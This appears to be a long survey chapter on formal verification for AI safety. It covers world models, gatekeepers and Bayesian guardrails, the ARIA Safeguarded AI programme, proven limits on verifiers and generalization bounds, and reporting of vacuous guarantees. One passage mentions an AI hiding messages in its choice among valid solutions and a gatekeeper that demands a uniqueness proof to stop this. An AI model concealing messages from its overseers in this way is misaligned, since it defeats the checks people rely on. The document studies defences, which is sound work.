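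A runtime monitor can supply that information by comparing what happens with what the model predicted. If they disagree, a trusted backup takes over, as in the simplex architecture. If the monitor caught 99 out of 100 model errors before they did harm, the effective ε would fall from 0.1% to 0.001%, and the guarantee for 1,000 steps would rise to 99%. The engineers would then have to show that the monitor is that reliable.

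### Whether anyone can overapproximate the world

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, declined an offer to co-author the guaranteed safe AI paper. He supports formal verification as one safety method among several, but he thinks it is absurd to claim that sound, non-vacuous overapproximations of the world are feasible. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that a world model doesn't solve the original problem ("you've just moved it around a bit"), because developers still have to show that the model matches reality. He would rather they list possible threats and work out whether each is a real problem.

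Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down where a regulator can challenge them. This is a good answer to the charge that the model adds nothing, but it doesn't show that a model can be both sound and tight. They also argue that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, accurate world models must be possible. That argument is weaker, because an AI system could predict the world well using knowledge that nobody can extract from its weights. The system also needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything that might go wrong.

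Another critic, Andrew Dickson, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that the most serious AI threats involve people and living things that nobody can model precisely. He cites the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to check the onboard software for internal faults, but software accounts for only about a fifth of the failure risk of Mars missions, and the tool proved nothing about the landing itself. In biology, one of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes of the life of one unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and simulating it would also require detailed measurements of their starting state.

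Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. If a machine must stay below 60 degrees, a model that correctly puts its temperature at no more than 50 is enough, even if it can't predict the temperature at any given moment. Where nobody knows the probabilities, the model can be *nondeterministic*, meaning it lists what might happen without saying how likely each possibility is. The verifier must then prove the system safe in every listed case. The delivery robot example in the section on reachability used this kind of model for the pedestrian.

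The dam could have a similar problem to the robot that froze. Suppose its gates can release 400 cubic metres of water per second. If the model allows any inflow up to 300, a controller that opens the gates early enough can always prevent an overflow. To allow for an unprecedented flood, the engineers might raise the limit to 500. The model is then more likely to include every real flood, but it also includes an inflow of 500 that never ends, which would make the dam overflow whatever the controller did. The engineers can again prove that the dam won't overflow only if they know something more, such as how long a flood of that size can last.

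Ammann's reply therefore deals with Dickson's demand for precise simulation, but Hatfield-Dodds's objection remains wherever too little is known to rule out the worst cases. Ammann recommends the method where the science is solid and small disturbances do not grow unpredictably, as in managing power grids and supply chains. She does not think it is a promising way to make chatbots safe, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally.

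She also excludes problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their behaviour averages out. Suppose each of 10,000 households has a 1% chance of boiling a kettle in a given minute. A nondeterministic model has to allow for all 10,000 kettles boiling at once. If the households act independently, the expected number is 100, and the total will almost certainly stay below 150. But independence is also a claim about the world, and it fails when a football match they are all watching reaches half-time.

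Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood fields when they discuss the proposal's feasibility, but say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when they discuss its importance. The paper's examples support his complaint, since they include household robots, a medical diagnosis system and an AI system that designs geoengineering projects to stabilise the climate. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could together cover a lot of ground, and that securing critical infrastructure would make a rogue AI system less dangerous. This is a reasonable case for funding the work, but it is a more modest claim than the paper's.

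### Viruses, DNA machines and gatekeepers

Advocates also disagree about how much of the world a proof needs to cover. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the boldest claim in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that building AI that provably meets human requirements is the only way to guarantee safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. One of their examples is a DNA synthesis machine that provably cannot make anything dangerous. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean that the machine must prove each sequence safe for humans, which he compared to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

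Ammann proposes a way to prove part of this without simulating a body. A virus has to enter a cell to infect it. Scientists could pair each protein the virus's genes produce with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the pair would let the virus in. Each model would need to cover only a patch of cell membrane 100 nanometres in radius. With 10 viral proteins and 3,000 human ones, this would take 30,000 simulations. If no pair allowed entry, the virus could not infect a human.

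The test is an overapproximation because it treats every sequence that could help a virus enter a cell as dangerous. Ammann grants that it would also bar some useful gene therapies, which often use modified viruses to carry genes into cells. She suggests recovering some of them by developing antibodies against the flagged sequences and refusing only those that no antibody can neutralise. She says all this is too hard for current technology.

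This is the dispute's most concrete example of a biological guarantee that might be informative, because it could clear many harmless sequences. But it may not be sound as described. HIV normally needs two different human proteins to enter a cell, so a test that checked whether any single pair was sufficient might clear it. The specification also covers only infection, and Dickson points out that a harmful sequence could instead enter a cell's DNA through gene editing.

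Steve Omohundro's version leaves biology out of the proof. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine cannot make anything else. Such a proof is far more feasible because it concerns an engineered device, but the claim that the permitted sequences are harmless rests on the board's judgement. A laboratory working on new sequences would also have to wait for approval.

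He proposes *gatekeepers* like this for AI systems in general. An AI system of any size may use any method to solve a problem, but it must submit its solution with a proof that the solution meets the specification. A small, trusted program checks the proof and blocks the solution if the check fails. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is very hard, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of code.

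The design doesn't require anyone to verify the network, so it avoids one of Hatfield-Dodds's objections, that a network with even a few billion parameters is far too large to verify. To guard against an AI system that hides messages in its choice between valid solutions, Ammann suggests that the gatekeeper could also require a proof that the solution is unique. The system could then only give the answer or withhold it.

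Gatekeepers still need a specification and, for anything physical, a world model. They may also be hard to sell. Hatfield-Dodds expects that explicit software will not match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so a company that accepted only proven solutions would lose business to one that didn't. He adds that a short loop of code can turn a tool that only answers questions into an agent, since a user can keep asking it what to do next and have a robot carry out the answers.

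### Bounding harm when nobody knows the right model

A developer who cannot settle on one world model can use several. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a guardrail that uses many theories of the world and updates the probability of each as data arrives. Before an AI agent acts, the guardrail computes an upper bound on the probability of harm and blocks the action if the bound is too high.

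If one theory in a set is correct and nobody knows which, the safest policy is to rely on the one that predicts the most harm. But a large set will usually include a theory that predicts disaster from any action, so the guardrail should consider only plausible theories.

Suppose the true theory is among those the guardrail considers and starts with probability p. Bengio and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its probability never falls below δp, however much data arrives. This leads to two bounds:

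1. Multiply each theory's current probability by the harm it predicts, and divide the largest product by δp. Since the true theory's own probability is at least δp, the result can't be lower than the harm that theory predicts.
2. Rank the theories from most to least probable. Drop any theory whose probability is less than a share α of the combined probability of itself and all those above it. The bound is the most harm that any remaining theory predicts, and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ if α is below δp.

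For example, suppose four theories each started with a probability of 25%.

| Theory | Current probability | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 1% |
| C | 8% | 5% |
| D | 2% | 90% |

Weighted by their probabilities, the theories predict a 2.6% chance of harm. For 95% confidence, δp is 0.05 × 0.25, or 1.25%. The first bound is 0.02 × 0.9 / 0.0125, which is 144% and therefore vacuous. For the second bound, α must be below 1.25%, so theory D is still included and the bound is 90%. For 90% confidence, α can be as high as 2.4%, which excludes theory D and lowers the second bound to 5%. A small change in the required confidence can therefore determine whether the guardrail allows the action.

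Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the first bound can be far above 100%. They tested the second in a simple game with ten possible actions. Each action earns a random reward, and the game ends in an explosion if the reward exceeds a threshold. They ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps each for every version of the guardrail.

With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost all actions, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories' predictions. The game had 1,024 theories, all equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005, where the guardrail rejected almost everything.

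Small risks also added up in the game, as they do in the formula for model errors. Bengio and colleagues included a guardrail that knew the true theory, but it often failed to prevent an explosion when it allowed a 10% chance of harm per action. This is because 25 actions at that risk end in an explosion 93% of the time.

They list overcaution as an open problem. Some simple theories might fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. A mentor might solve this by showing the agent which actions are safe. The proofs also assume that the true theory is in the set, which is easy to arrange in a game with 1,024 possibilities but much harder in the real world.

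### ARIA's change of direction

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, has backed these ideas with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple launched. The programme was originally meant to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

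By November 2025, ARIA had cancelled the second phase of the programme's machine-learning work, which was meant to develop specialised AI systems for the programme's tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the necessary abilities would therefore probably arrive without the programme's help. The application deadline was close, and he thought ARIA would more likely than not reject all the applicants.

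Dalrymple later became a technical adviser, and Ammann took over as programme director. Her new statement of the programme's aims, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves the £18 million set aside for machine learning to tools that help AI agents write formal models and proofs. Her second reason for the change is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Energy, transport and medical devices may follow as the tools improve.

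The document also lists as unsolved a problem Dickson had raised. A buyer who receives a proof about a machine needs some way to know that the proof describes the machine they bought, with no faults or hidden changes. Ammann had earlier suggested cryptographic checks and tamper-resistant hardware, and now says that adapting existing methods will take further work.

ARIA's *Funding opportunities* offers £20 million for three to six teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, which other teams will then attack. In an earlier American programme, verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter. Writing the proofs took a lot of skilled labour, which AI may now reduce. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reports that AI wrote programs with proofs of correctness in 82% of attempts in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and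 27% in Lean. His team is also working on a verified version of the messaging app Signal.

ARIA's decision is not evidence that sound world models are impossible, because neither of its stated reasons was a failed attempt to build one. ARIA's *Funded projects* still lists teams that aim to "soundly over approximate" a wide range of fields. But the new plan postpones the test that would settle the dispute. Software is the easiest place to use the method, because a program's behaviour follows from its code and the rules of its language, so a model can be almost exact. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both consider verification useful there. If the new software withstands attack, it will show that AI can make such proofs practical on a larger scale, but not that anyone can model a hospital or a city soundly enough to prove an AI system safe in it. Dickson expected AI to help much more with proofs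 than with models of the physical world, and Tegmark's results concern only the proofs.

### A bet about a lock

A small physical test could come sooner. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) proposed several projects, including a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds bet one of the guaranteed safe AI paper's co-authors $10,000 to $1,000 that the lock project would not succeed.

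Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified lock design, or if nobody has made at least three matching copies. If the locks exist by then, experts can study the design and have until the end of 2027 to pick a lock. The design must also allow at least a thousand different keys, all of them secure.

A lock is a fair test of the method because it is small and engineers understand its materials well. But the proof would need a model of every tool and movement an attacker might try, and a definition of "picking" that includes tricks nobody has thought of yet. At these odds, the co-author needs only a one in eleven chance of success to break even on average, so accepting the bet did not require much confidence. Hatfield-Dodds also wins if nobody tries to build the lock, and in that case the result would be weak evidence about whether such a proof is possible.

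## Whether looseness can be removed

The dispute over world models is partly about whether a sound model can also be tight. Researchers have proved theorems on the same question for verifiers, reachable sets and generalization bounds. Some show that, under certain assumptions, part of the looseness can never be removed, but most of these results apply to only one method.

### Exact verification is hard in the worst case

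In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a specification is *NP-complete*. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and one that did would give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems.

Proofs of this kind hide a logic puzzle inside a network. Suppose a puzzle has m conditions of the form "A, B or C must be true". Give each statement an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. The expression

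1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

is 1 if any of the three statements is true and 0 if all are false. The network adds up these expressions for all m conditions. For each input x, it then subtracts x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so half-true answers lose points. The output reaches m only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output stays below m could therefore solve any such puzzle quickly.

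Unless fast algorithms exist for all NP-complete problems, which most computer scientists doubt, every fast, sound verifier, present or future, must fail to prove some true properties. But this result concerns the hardest networks, and a network trained on photographs may be much easier to verify than one built to encode a puzzle. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled 94% of the instances in the 2026 competition.

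Whether looseness can be removed depends heavily on how the network was trained. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues ran an exact solver on small MNIST networks with a one-hour time limit. On networks trained to suit a relaxation, the solver finished and gave the exact error rate under attack. On an adversarially trained network of the same size, it ran out of time on many images and could only place the error rate between 16% and 34%.

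### The barrier for single-neuron relaxations

Salman and colleagues mainly wanted to know how far fast relaxations could improve. They studied methods, such as CROWN, that relax each neuron separately. The triangle relaxation is the tightest such method for ReLU networks.

Salman and colleagues proved that an alternative, the *dual* approach, at best matches the triangle relaxation, even though it starts from the network's exact equations. The dual approach allows the equations to be broken but adds a weighted linear penalty for each violation. Any set of weights gives a valid bound, so the program searches for the weights that give the best one. Even the best weights don't improve on the triangle relaxation, because linear penalties give the same bound for ReLU's bent line as for the smallest convex shape around it, which is the triangle. The theorem also covers other common activation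 functions, provided they act on each neuron separately.

To measure the effect of this barrier, they solved the triangle relaxation exactly on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 years of processor time. The table gives results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The last three columns show upper limits on the error rate under attack.

| Training | Allowed change | Error under a real attack | Exact solver, with time limit | Best single-neuron relaxation | Fast relaxation |
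|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.9% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| To suit a relaxation | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

For the adversarially trained network, the best relaxation removed about ten points of looseness and left at least 27. In a separate test on ten MNIST images, attacks on ordinary and adversarially trained networks had to change the image 1.5 to 5 times as much as the relaxations could certify as safe. Some of that gap may exist because the attacks missed smaller changes that would have worked.

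One way past the barrier still treats neurons separately but uses each neuron's individual inputs, not just their weighted sum. Consider a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The triangle relaxation uses only the sum. When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1, the sum is 0, and the triangle allows an output of up to 1 although the real output is 0. A relaxation that uses both inputs can also require the output to be at most x₁ + 1 and at most x₂ + 1, and the second limit forces the output to 0 here. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops relaxations of this type, and its fast algorithm beat the best result that any method subject to the barrier could achieve.

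Relaxing several neurons jointly overcomes the barrier but doesn't remove all looseness. In the earlier network with neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), at least one of the two is always 0, but the smallest convex shape around their joint outputs still includes the point where both equal 0.5. If the next layer computes the smaller of the two, the true answer is always 0, but the relaxation allows 0.5. Relaxing both layers together would fix this example. More recent work by Mao, Zhang and Vechev shows that joint relaxations of any fixed number of layers still fail on some deeper networks, and that splitting the inputs can close the gap. Convex relaxations of limited size therefore sometimes need branch and bound to remove the looseness.

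### Limits on intervals, Lipschitz constants and smoothing

Interval propagation has a stricter limit. Mirman and colleagues proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true specification about those points that intervals cannot prove. Some of the same researchers had earlier shown that for any continuous function, there is a network that approximates it as closely as desired and has almost exact interval bounds. The results are compatible because almost exact bounds still leave some specifications unproved. They also help explain why interval methods depend so much on training.

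Lipschitz certificates for ReLU networks miss some robust points because flat surfaces cannot match the curved edge of the robust region. Leino proved that the same is true of any certificate whose limits are flat-sided on such networks. Smooth activation functions avoid the problem, and extra neurons reduce it. In a two-dimensional example, two hidden neurons were enough to separate the classes robustly, but certifying nearly all the points took 200 neurons. Leino warns that training rounds off corners only near the training examples, so a network may be robust around a new image and still fail to certify it.

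Randomized smoothing isn't subject to this limit, because averaging over noise rounds the corners, but it struggles against attackers who may change every pixel a little. Suppose an attacker brightens all d values in an image by ε. The image's average brightness also rises by ε, while the noise in that average has a standard deviation of only σ/√d. In a large image, this rise is much larger than the noise, so a network that responded to average brightness could change its answer. A certificate based only on how often each class wins cannot rule out such a network.

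The certified change per pixel value therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. A 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, so √d is about 388. With 100,000 noisy copies, the largest certifiable distance is about 3.8σ. Certifying a change of 8/255 per value would require a σ of about 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white, and no network could recognise the picture through that much noise. In 2020, Yang and colleagues showed that no other type of noise avoids this scaling. The limit does not affect certificates for total distance, and a method that used more information about the network might get around it.

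### Systems that no algorithm can decide

A complete verifier for a ReLU network will eventually finish. But some verification problems can't be solved even with unlimited computing time. *Hybrid systems*, such as a heater controlled by a thermostat, combine continuous change with sudden switches. Reachability for hybrid systems in general is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case.

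The proof builds a hybrid system that works as a computer. It can store a whole number n as the position 1/2^n on a track, so halving the position adds 1 to the number. By design, the system enters an unsafe region exactly when its program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop, so none can determine, for every such system, whether it is safe.

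The construction needs unlimited time and perfect precision. On a track one metre long, storing the number 40 means controlling a position to about a hundredth of the width of an atom. Verifiers can avoid undecidability by checking a limited period of time and accepting a small tolerance. They then report either that the system is safe or that a slightly disturbed version of it could fail, and an engineer would want to fix a system with so little margin anyway. In the reachability competition, the number of dimensions and the growth of errors were much more serious obstacles than undecidability.

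### When a network generalizes and its bound cannot show it

Many generalization bounds rely on *uniform convergence*. They limit the gap between training error and true error for every network in a class at once, including whichever one training selects. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) noticed that some of these bounds get worse with more data. They trained five-layer MNIST networks on datasets of different sizes, updating the weights after each example. At the rates they measured, 16 times as much data cuts the test error to about 30% of its former value but makes the bounds more than six times as large. The bounds depend on the size of the weights, which grew with the amount of data. The problem was less severe with larger batches of examples.

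They then built a case in which every bound of this type must fail. Each input has a short part that reveals its label and a long part that is pure noise. A simple linear classifier learns by adding up the training examples, so its weights record both the signal and the noise in each example. A positive score means a correct answer:

- On a training example, the signal contributes about 4 and the familiar noise about 32, for a total of 36.
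- On a new example, the signal contributes 4 and the unfamiliar noise almost nothing, so the classifier is still right.
- If someone reverses the noise in a training example, the total is 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier is wrong.

The classifier therefore has almost no errors on new data but gets every example in the reversed training set wrong. That reversed set was as likely to occur as the original. A uniform-convergence bound may exclude a small share of unlucky datasets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier, and each classifier has its own bad dataset. So the bound must allow for a gap of almost 100%, even if it covers only the accurate classifiers that training produces.

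The proof assumes many more noise dimensions than training examples, and it covers only bounds that limit the gap in both directions, as those from existing techniques do. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons, trained to separate two spheres of slightly different sizes. They don't claim all networks behave this way, and they exclude training with explicit penalties on the weights. According to *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), later attempts to save uniform convergence had to study either a substitute for the trained model or a restricted problem.

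### Bounds that would be tight everywhere

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that no bound for large models can be *uniformly tight* if it depends only on the training set, the trained model and the class of possible models. A uniformly tight bound is close to the true error for every training algorithm and every source of data.

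Suppose there are 100 images, each with one of two labels, and the hypothesis class contains every possible labelling. Two algorithms are trained on the same 50 labels. The first happens to output the correct labelling, so its error is 0. The second picks at random from the labellings that fit the 50 known labels, so it gets about half of the other images wrong, for an overall error of about 25%. Both fit the training labels perfectly, and a bound computed only from the data and the output can't distinguish the lucky algorithm from the other. The best single estimate of the error is therefore 12.5%, which is off by about 12.5 points in both cases.

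Tailoring a bound to the algorithm that produced the model only partly reduces its looseness. An algorithm that learns well from limited data favors some patterns over others. If the data fit a favored pattern, the algorithm returns it, but a different pattern may have produced the same data. In one example with 11 possible labels, the true error is either 0 or about 91%. No estimate based on the algorithm and the training data can be within 45 percentage points of the true error more than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip between the two values.

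These theorems don't rule out a tight bound for a particular network trained on particular data. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about which published bounds the theorems cover, and that someone who can check a bound on the model at hand may not care about uniform tightness. They recommend that anyone proposing a bound state the data or algorithms for which it should be tight.

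The underlying problem is old. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates it with a function on the numbers 0 to 18 that maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it maps 0 to 0, but a cubic formula that fits the same three points maps 0 to 9, and the data alone don't favour either answer. Past experience can't settle this without a further assumption, because expecting new problems to resemble old ones is also a guess that goes beyond the data.

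Other limits concern particular learning methods. An algorithm is *uniformly stable* if replacing one training example changes its loss on any example by at most a small amount γ. The best general bound on the gap between training and true loss is roughly γ + L/√n, where L is the largest possible loss and n is the number of training examples. Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, proved that no bound covering all such algorithms can be much lower. Researchers can still get tighter bounds by analysing a specific algorithm, as *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) does for gradient-based training.

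Sometimes a bound is high because the learning rule can perform badly. Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, studied a rule that balances training error against KL divergence from a prior. With the standard Bayesian balance, the rule's error can stay near 28% however much data it receives, even if a simple alternative has an error of 10%. Their upper and lower limits match, so no better proof could lower the bound. Changing the rule to give the divergence more weight as the data grow reduces its error to 10%.

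### How some PAC-Bayes bounds escape

PAC-Bayes bounds for ordinary, fixed networks are generally loose in Nagarajan and Kolter's example too. They proved that neither of the two usual ways to convert a bound on a randomized classifier into one on a fixed network gives a small bound in this case. For the method that adds a term for the effect of perturbing the weights, however, they proved only that the bound is at least about 22%, which would be far above the true error but not vacuous.

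Bounds on randomized or compressed networks can avoid this looseness because they apply to a different classifier from the original network. In the linear example, deleting the weights for the noisy part of the input leaves a classifier with very few parameters and a good bound. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that randomization and compression have a similar effect on real networks, removing irregularities that have little effect on new data but make the bound loose.

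They argue that in their example no uniform-convergence bound can extend the simplified classifier's guarantee to the original. The surrogate method of Bazinet and colleagues can, by measuring how often the two classifiers disagree on new, unlabelled inputs. Here the two would almost never disagree, so the original would get a good bound as well.

A well-chosen prior can also make a bound tighter. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the KL penalty becomes manageable in large networks once researchers fit the prior along the training path. Such a bound uses information about both the algorithm and the data, so Gastpar and colleagues' first theorem does not rule out a tight bound of this kind.

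### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Most verifiers use a network's weights but not a description of the algorithm it has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether understanding that algorithm could make proofs shorter without making them vacuous. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all.

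The transformers had learned a simple method. Each gives a number about 3.4 times as much *attention*, or weight, as the next smaller number, then copies the number with the most attention. The researchers turned this explanation into 102 proof strategies, and the table shows average results for some of them. Always answering 63 would be right about 6% of the time.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
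|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use most of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared inputs | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Simplify two components, without the corrections | 4 million | 0.0003% |

The second proof takes about four million times less compute than running every input and loses less than five points. It works because if one of these transformers is right on certain simpler inputs built from the same numbers, it must also be right on the full input. The proofs that take less compute replace parts of the model with simplified versions and assume the worst about what is left over.

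The correction for shared inputs addresses the problem in the earlier subtraction example, where a quick analysis doesn't account for two parts depending on the same number. It moves most of the shared effect into one part before taking the worst cases, which doubles the proven accuracy in the table.

Better explanations also gave tighter bounds. One set of proofs treats the attention pattern as if it depended only on the size of each number. Among proofs of similar length, the bounds were tighter for models that fitted this description more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to test explanations, because a wrong or incomplete explanation leads to a weak bound or a long proof.

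The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. When they simplified each of three matrices separately, each error was small. In the real model, the errors mostly did not reinforce one another, but nobody had a short explanation of why, so the proof had to assume the worst combination. That combination was orders of magnitude larger than the real error and made the bound vacuous. They suspect that in many networks no short explanation exists. One remedy they suggest is to replace the worst case with a heuristic estimate like those of Christiano and colleagues, which would give up soundness.

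In 2024, Wu and colleagues applied the method to networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proofs ran about three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Earlier explanations of the same kind of network had produced no informative bounds. But the new proofs saved far less time than those for the four-number task, and both tasks are tiny compared with language. Gross and colleagues' transformers also had only one layer and lacked some standard components of language models.

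### How far each limit reaches

| Limit | What it binds | Known ways around it |
|---|---|---|
| Undecidable reachability | Every method, on some hybrid systems | A time limit and a tolerance |
| NP-completeness | Every fast verifier, on some networks | More time, or training for verifiability |
| No uniformly tight bound | Every bound computed from training data without further assumptions | Assumptions about the data or algorithm, or fresh data |
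| Convex barrier | Relaxations of one neuron at a time | Wider or joint relaxations, and splitting |
| Interval limits | Interval propagation | Other relaxations, and splitting |
| Flat-sided certificates | Lipschitz certificates for ReLU networks | Smooth activations or more neurons |
| Shrinking change per pixel | Smoothing based on class frequencies | Certificates for total distance |
| Failure of uniform convergence | Two-sided bounds on the original network, in some cases | A modified network or fresh data |

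The first three limits apply to every method, but only in the worst case, so they don't show that any particular practical system is impossible to verify. For example, alpha-beta-CROWN left 77 vision-transformer instances unresolved in 2026, and we can't tell from NP-completeness whether a better verifier could resolve them.

The limits also differ in what it would take to overcome them. A ReLU network's weights contain everything needed to decide whether it meets a specification, so the only obstacle is computing time. No amount of computing can determine a network's error on new data from the training set alone, so developers have to collect more data or make an assumption that others can challenge.

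## How vacuity is detected and reported

A vacuous guarantee is hard to spot because it is as correct as an informative one and is reported the same way, as a theorem or a "pass". Practitioners usually check for vacuity by comparing a bound with its trivial value, using a proof and an attack to bound the true value from opposite sides, or counting the cases a verifier left unresolved, but empty specifications need a different check.

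### Comparing a bound with its trivial value

The simplest check is to divide the bound by the trivial value. The bound is vacuous if the result is 1 or more, as with the 590% bound in the first section, which gives 5.9.

Whether a guarantee is vacuous depends on the trivial value the analyst compares it with. Suppose 1% of a bank's card payments are fraudulent, and an analyst proves that a fraud detector errs on at most 5% of payments. This bound is well below both 100% and the 50% error rate of a coin toss. But a program that labels every payment honest errs on only 1%, so the proof doesn't show that the detector is better than no detector. For error rates, the fairest trivial value is the error rate of the best rule that ignores the input.

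Some software also caps its bounds at 100%, since no error rate can be higher. A reader who sees "100%" then can't tell whether the calculation gave 101% or 947%, which matters to anyone trying to tighten the bound.

Another check applies the bound to the best classifier that could exist. If the bound is vacuous even for that classifier, the fault is in the bound. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (Than, Phan and Vu, 2024) applies this check to a family of bounds that divide the possible inputs into regions. These bounds add a term for the largest difference in loss between a training example and any other input in its region. Suppose two classes overlap, as blurred photographs of wolves and huskies might, so that even the ideal classifier errs on 1% of inputs. If it gets one photograph in a region right and another wrong, the loss differs by 1, and that term alone brings the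 bound to 100%. The paper proves that no finite division of the overlapping area avoids this. Its own bounds weight each region by its share of the training examples, so a few regions with large differences add little, and two of these bounds are often non-vacuous for networks trained on ImageNet.

### A proof on one side and an attack on the other

Suppose a team runs both a verifier and an attack on 1,000 images.

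| Outcome | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved robust | 400 | 40% |
| Survived the attack, but no proof | 150 | 15% |
| Misclassified, or changed by the attack | 450 | 45% |

The first two groups together are the images that survive the attack, so the true robust accuracy is between 40% and 55%. The table doesn't show how much of the 15-point gap comes from robust images the verifier failed to prove and how much from vulnerable images the attack missed. If the true figure is 54%, the verifier failed to prove 140 robust images and the attack missed only 10 vulnerable ones. If it is 41%, the verifier failed on only 10 and the attack missed 140.

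The team can learn more by improving each method in turn and seeing which limit moves. It can also pick 30 of the 150 undecided images at random and run a complete verifier on them for as long as necessary. If the verifier proves 24 robust and finds counterexamples for 6, about 80% of the gap is probably looseness in the proof, and the best estimate of robust accuracy is 52%. With only 30 images, the 95% range is about 49% to 54%. If some of the 30 never finish, the team has to count them as undecided, because they are unlikely to be typical.

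Reporting only one end of the bracket can make the same network look weak or strong, depending on which end is chosen. Reporting both also shows where work is needed, because a better verifier can gain little when the bracket is narrow, as it is for AD-CERT at 8/255.

### Counting the unknowns

The share of unknown verdicts shows how often the analysis was inconclusive. It depends on the time limit and the hardware, so it means little unless the report states both. Two reporting practices can hide it entirely.

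One mistake is to treat "no violation found" as a pass. *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (2026) describes an AI agent that writes test set-ups for CBMC, a verifier for C programs. In three real cases, CBMC found the known fault in the old code and reported no violation in the corrected code. But some of the verdicts on the corrected code were "safe" and others were "unknown", and the paper marks the two with different symbols. Only the "safe" verdicts prove that the repair worked.

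The other is to leave unknown cases out of the total. If the team in the last example dropped its 150 undecided images, its certified accuracy would rise from 40% to 47% (400 of 850) without the team proving anything more. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes this happening by accident. The researchers altered files to test whether the automatic checks that decide if an AI agent has finished a task would notice. The checks returned an error on 84 of the 233 altered files. The researchers' software recorded these as "not judged" and left them out, and the error rate among the rest looked perfect.

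### "Non-vacuous" does not mean safe

Beating the trivial value is a very weak test of a bound, but some authors treat passing it as approval. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a University of Hong Kong doctoral thesis, computes PAC-Bayes bounds for Llama 2 models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The thesis divides each bound by the loss of random guessing, so the trivial value is 1. Its rule for developers is that an adaptation is "certified safe" if the scaled bound is below 1.

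| Model | Bound, counting tokens | The same in bits per token | Bound, counting documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 0.918 | 14.3 | 1.148 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 0.873 | 13.6 | 1.117 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 0.822 | 12.8 | 1.071 |

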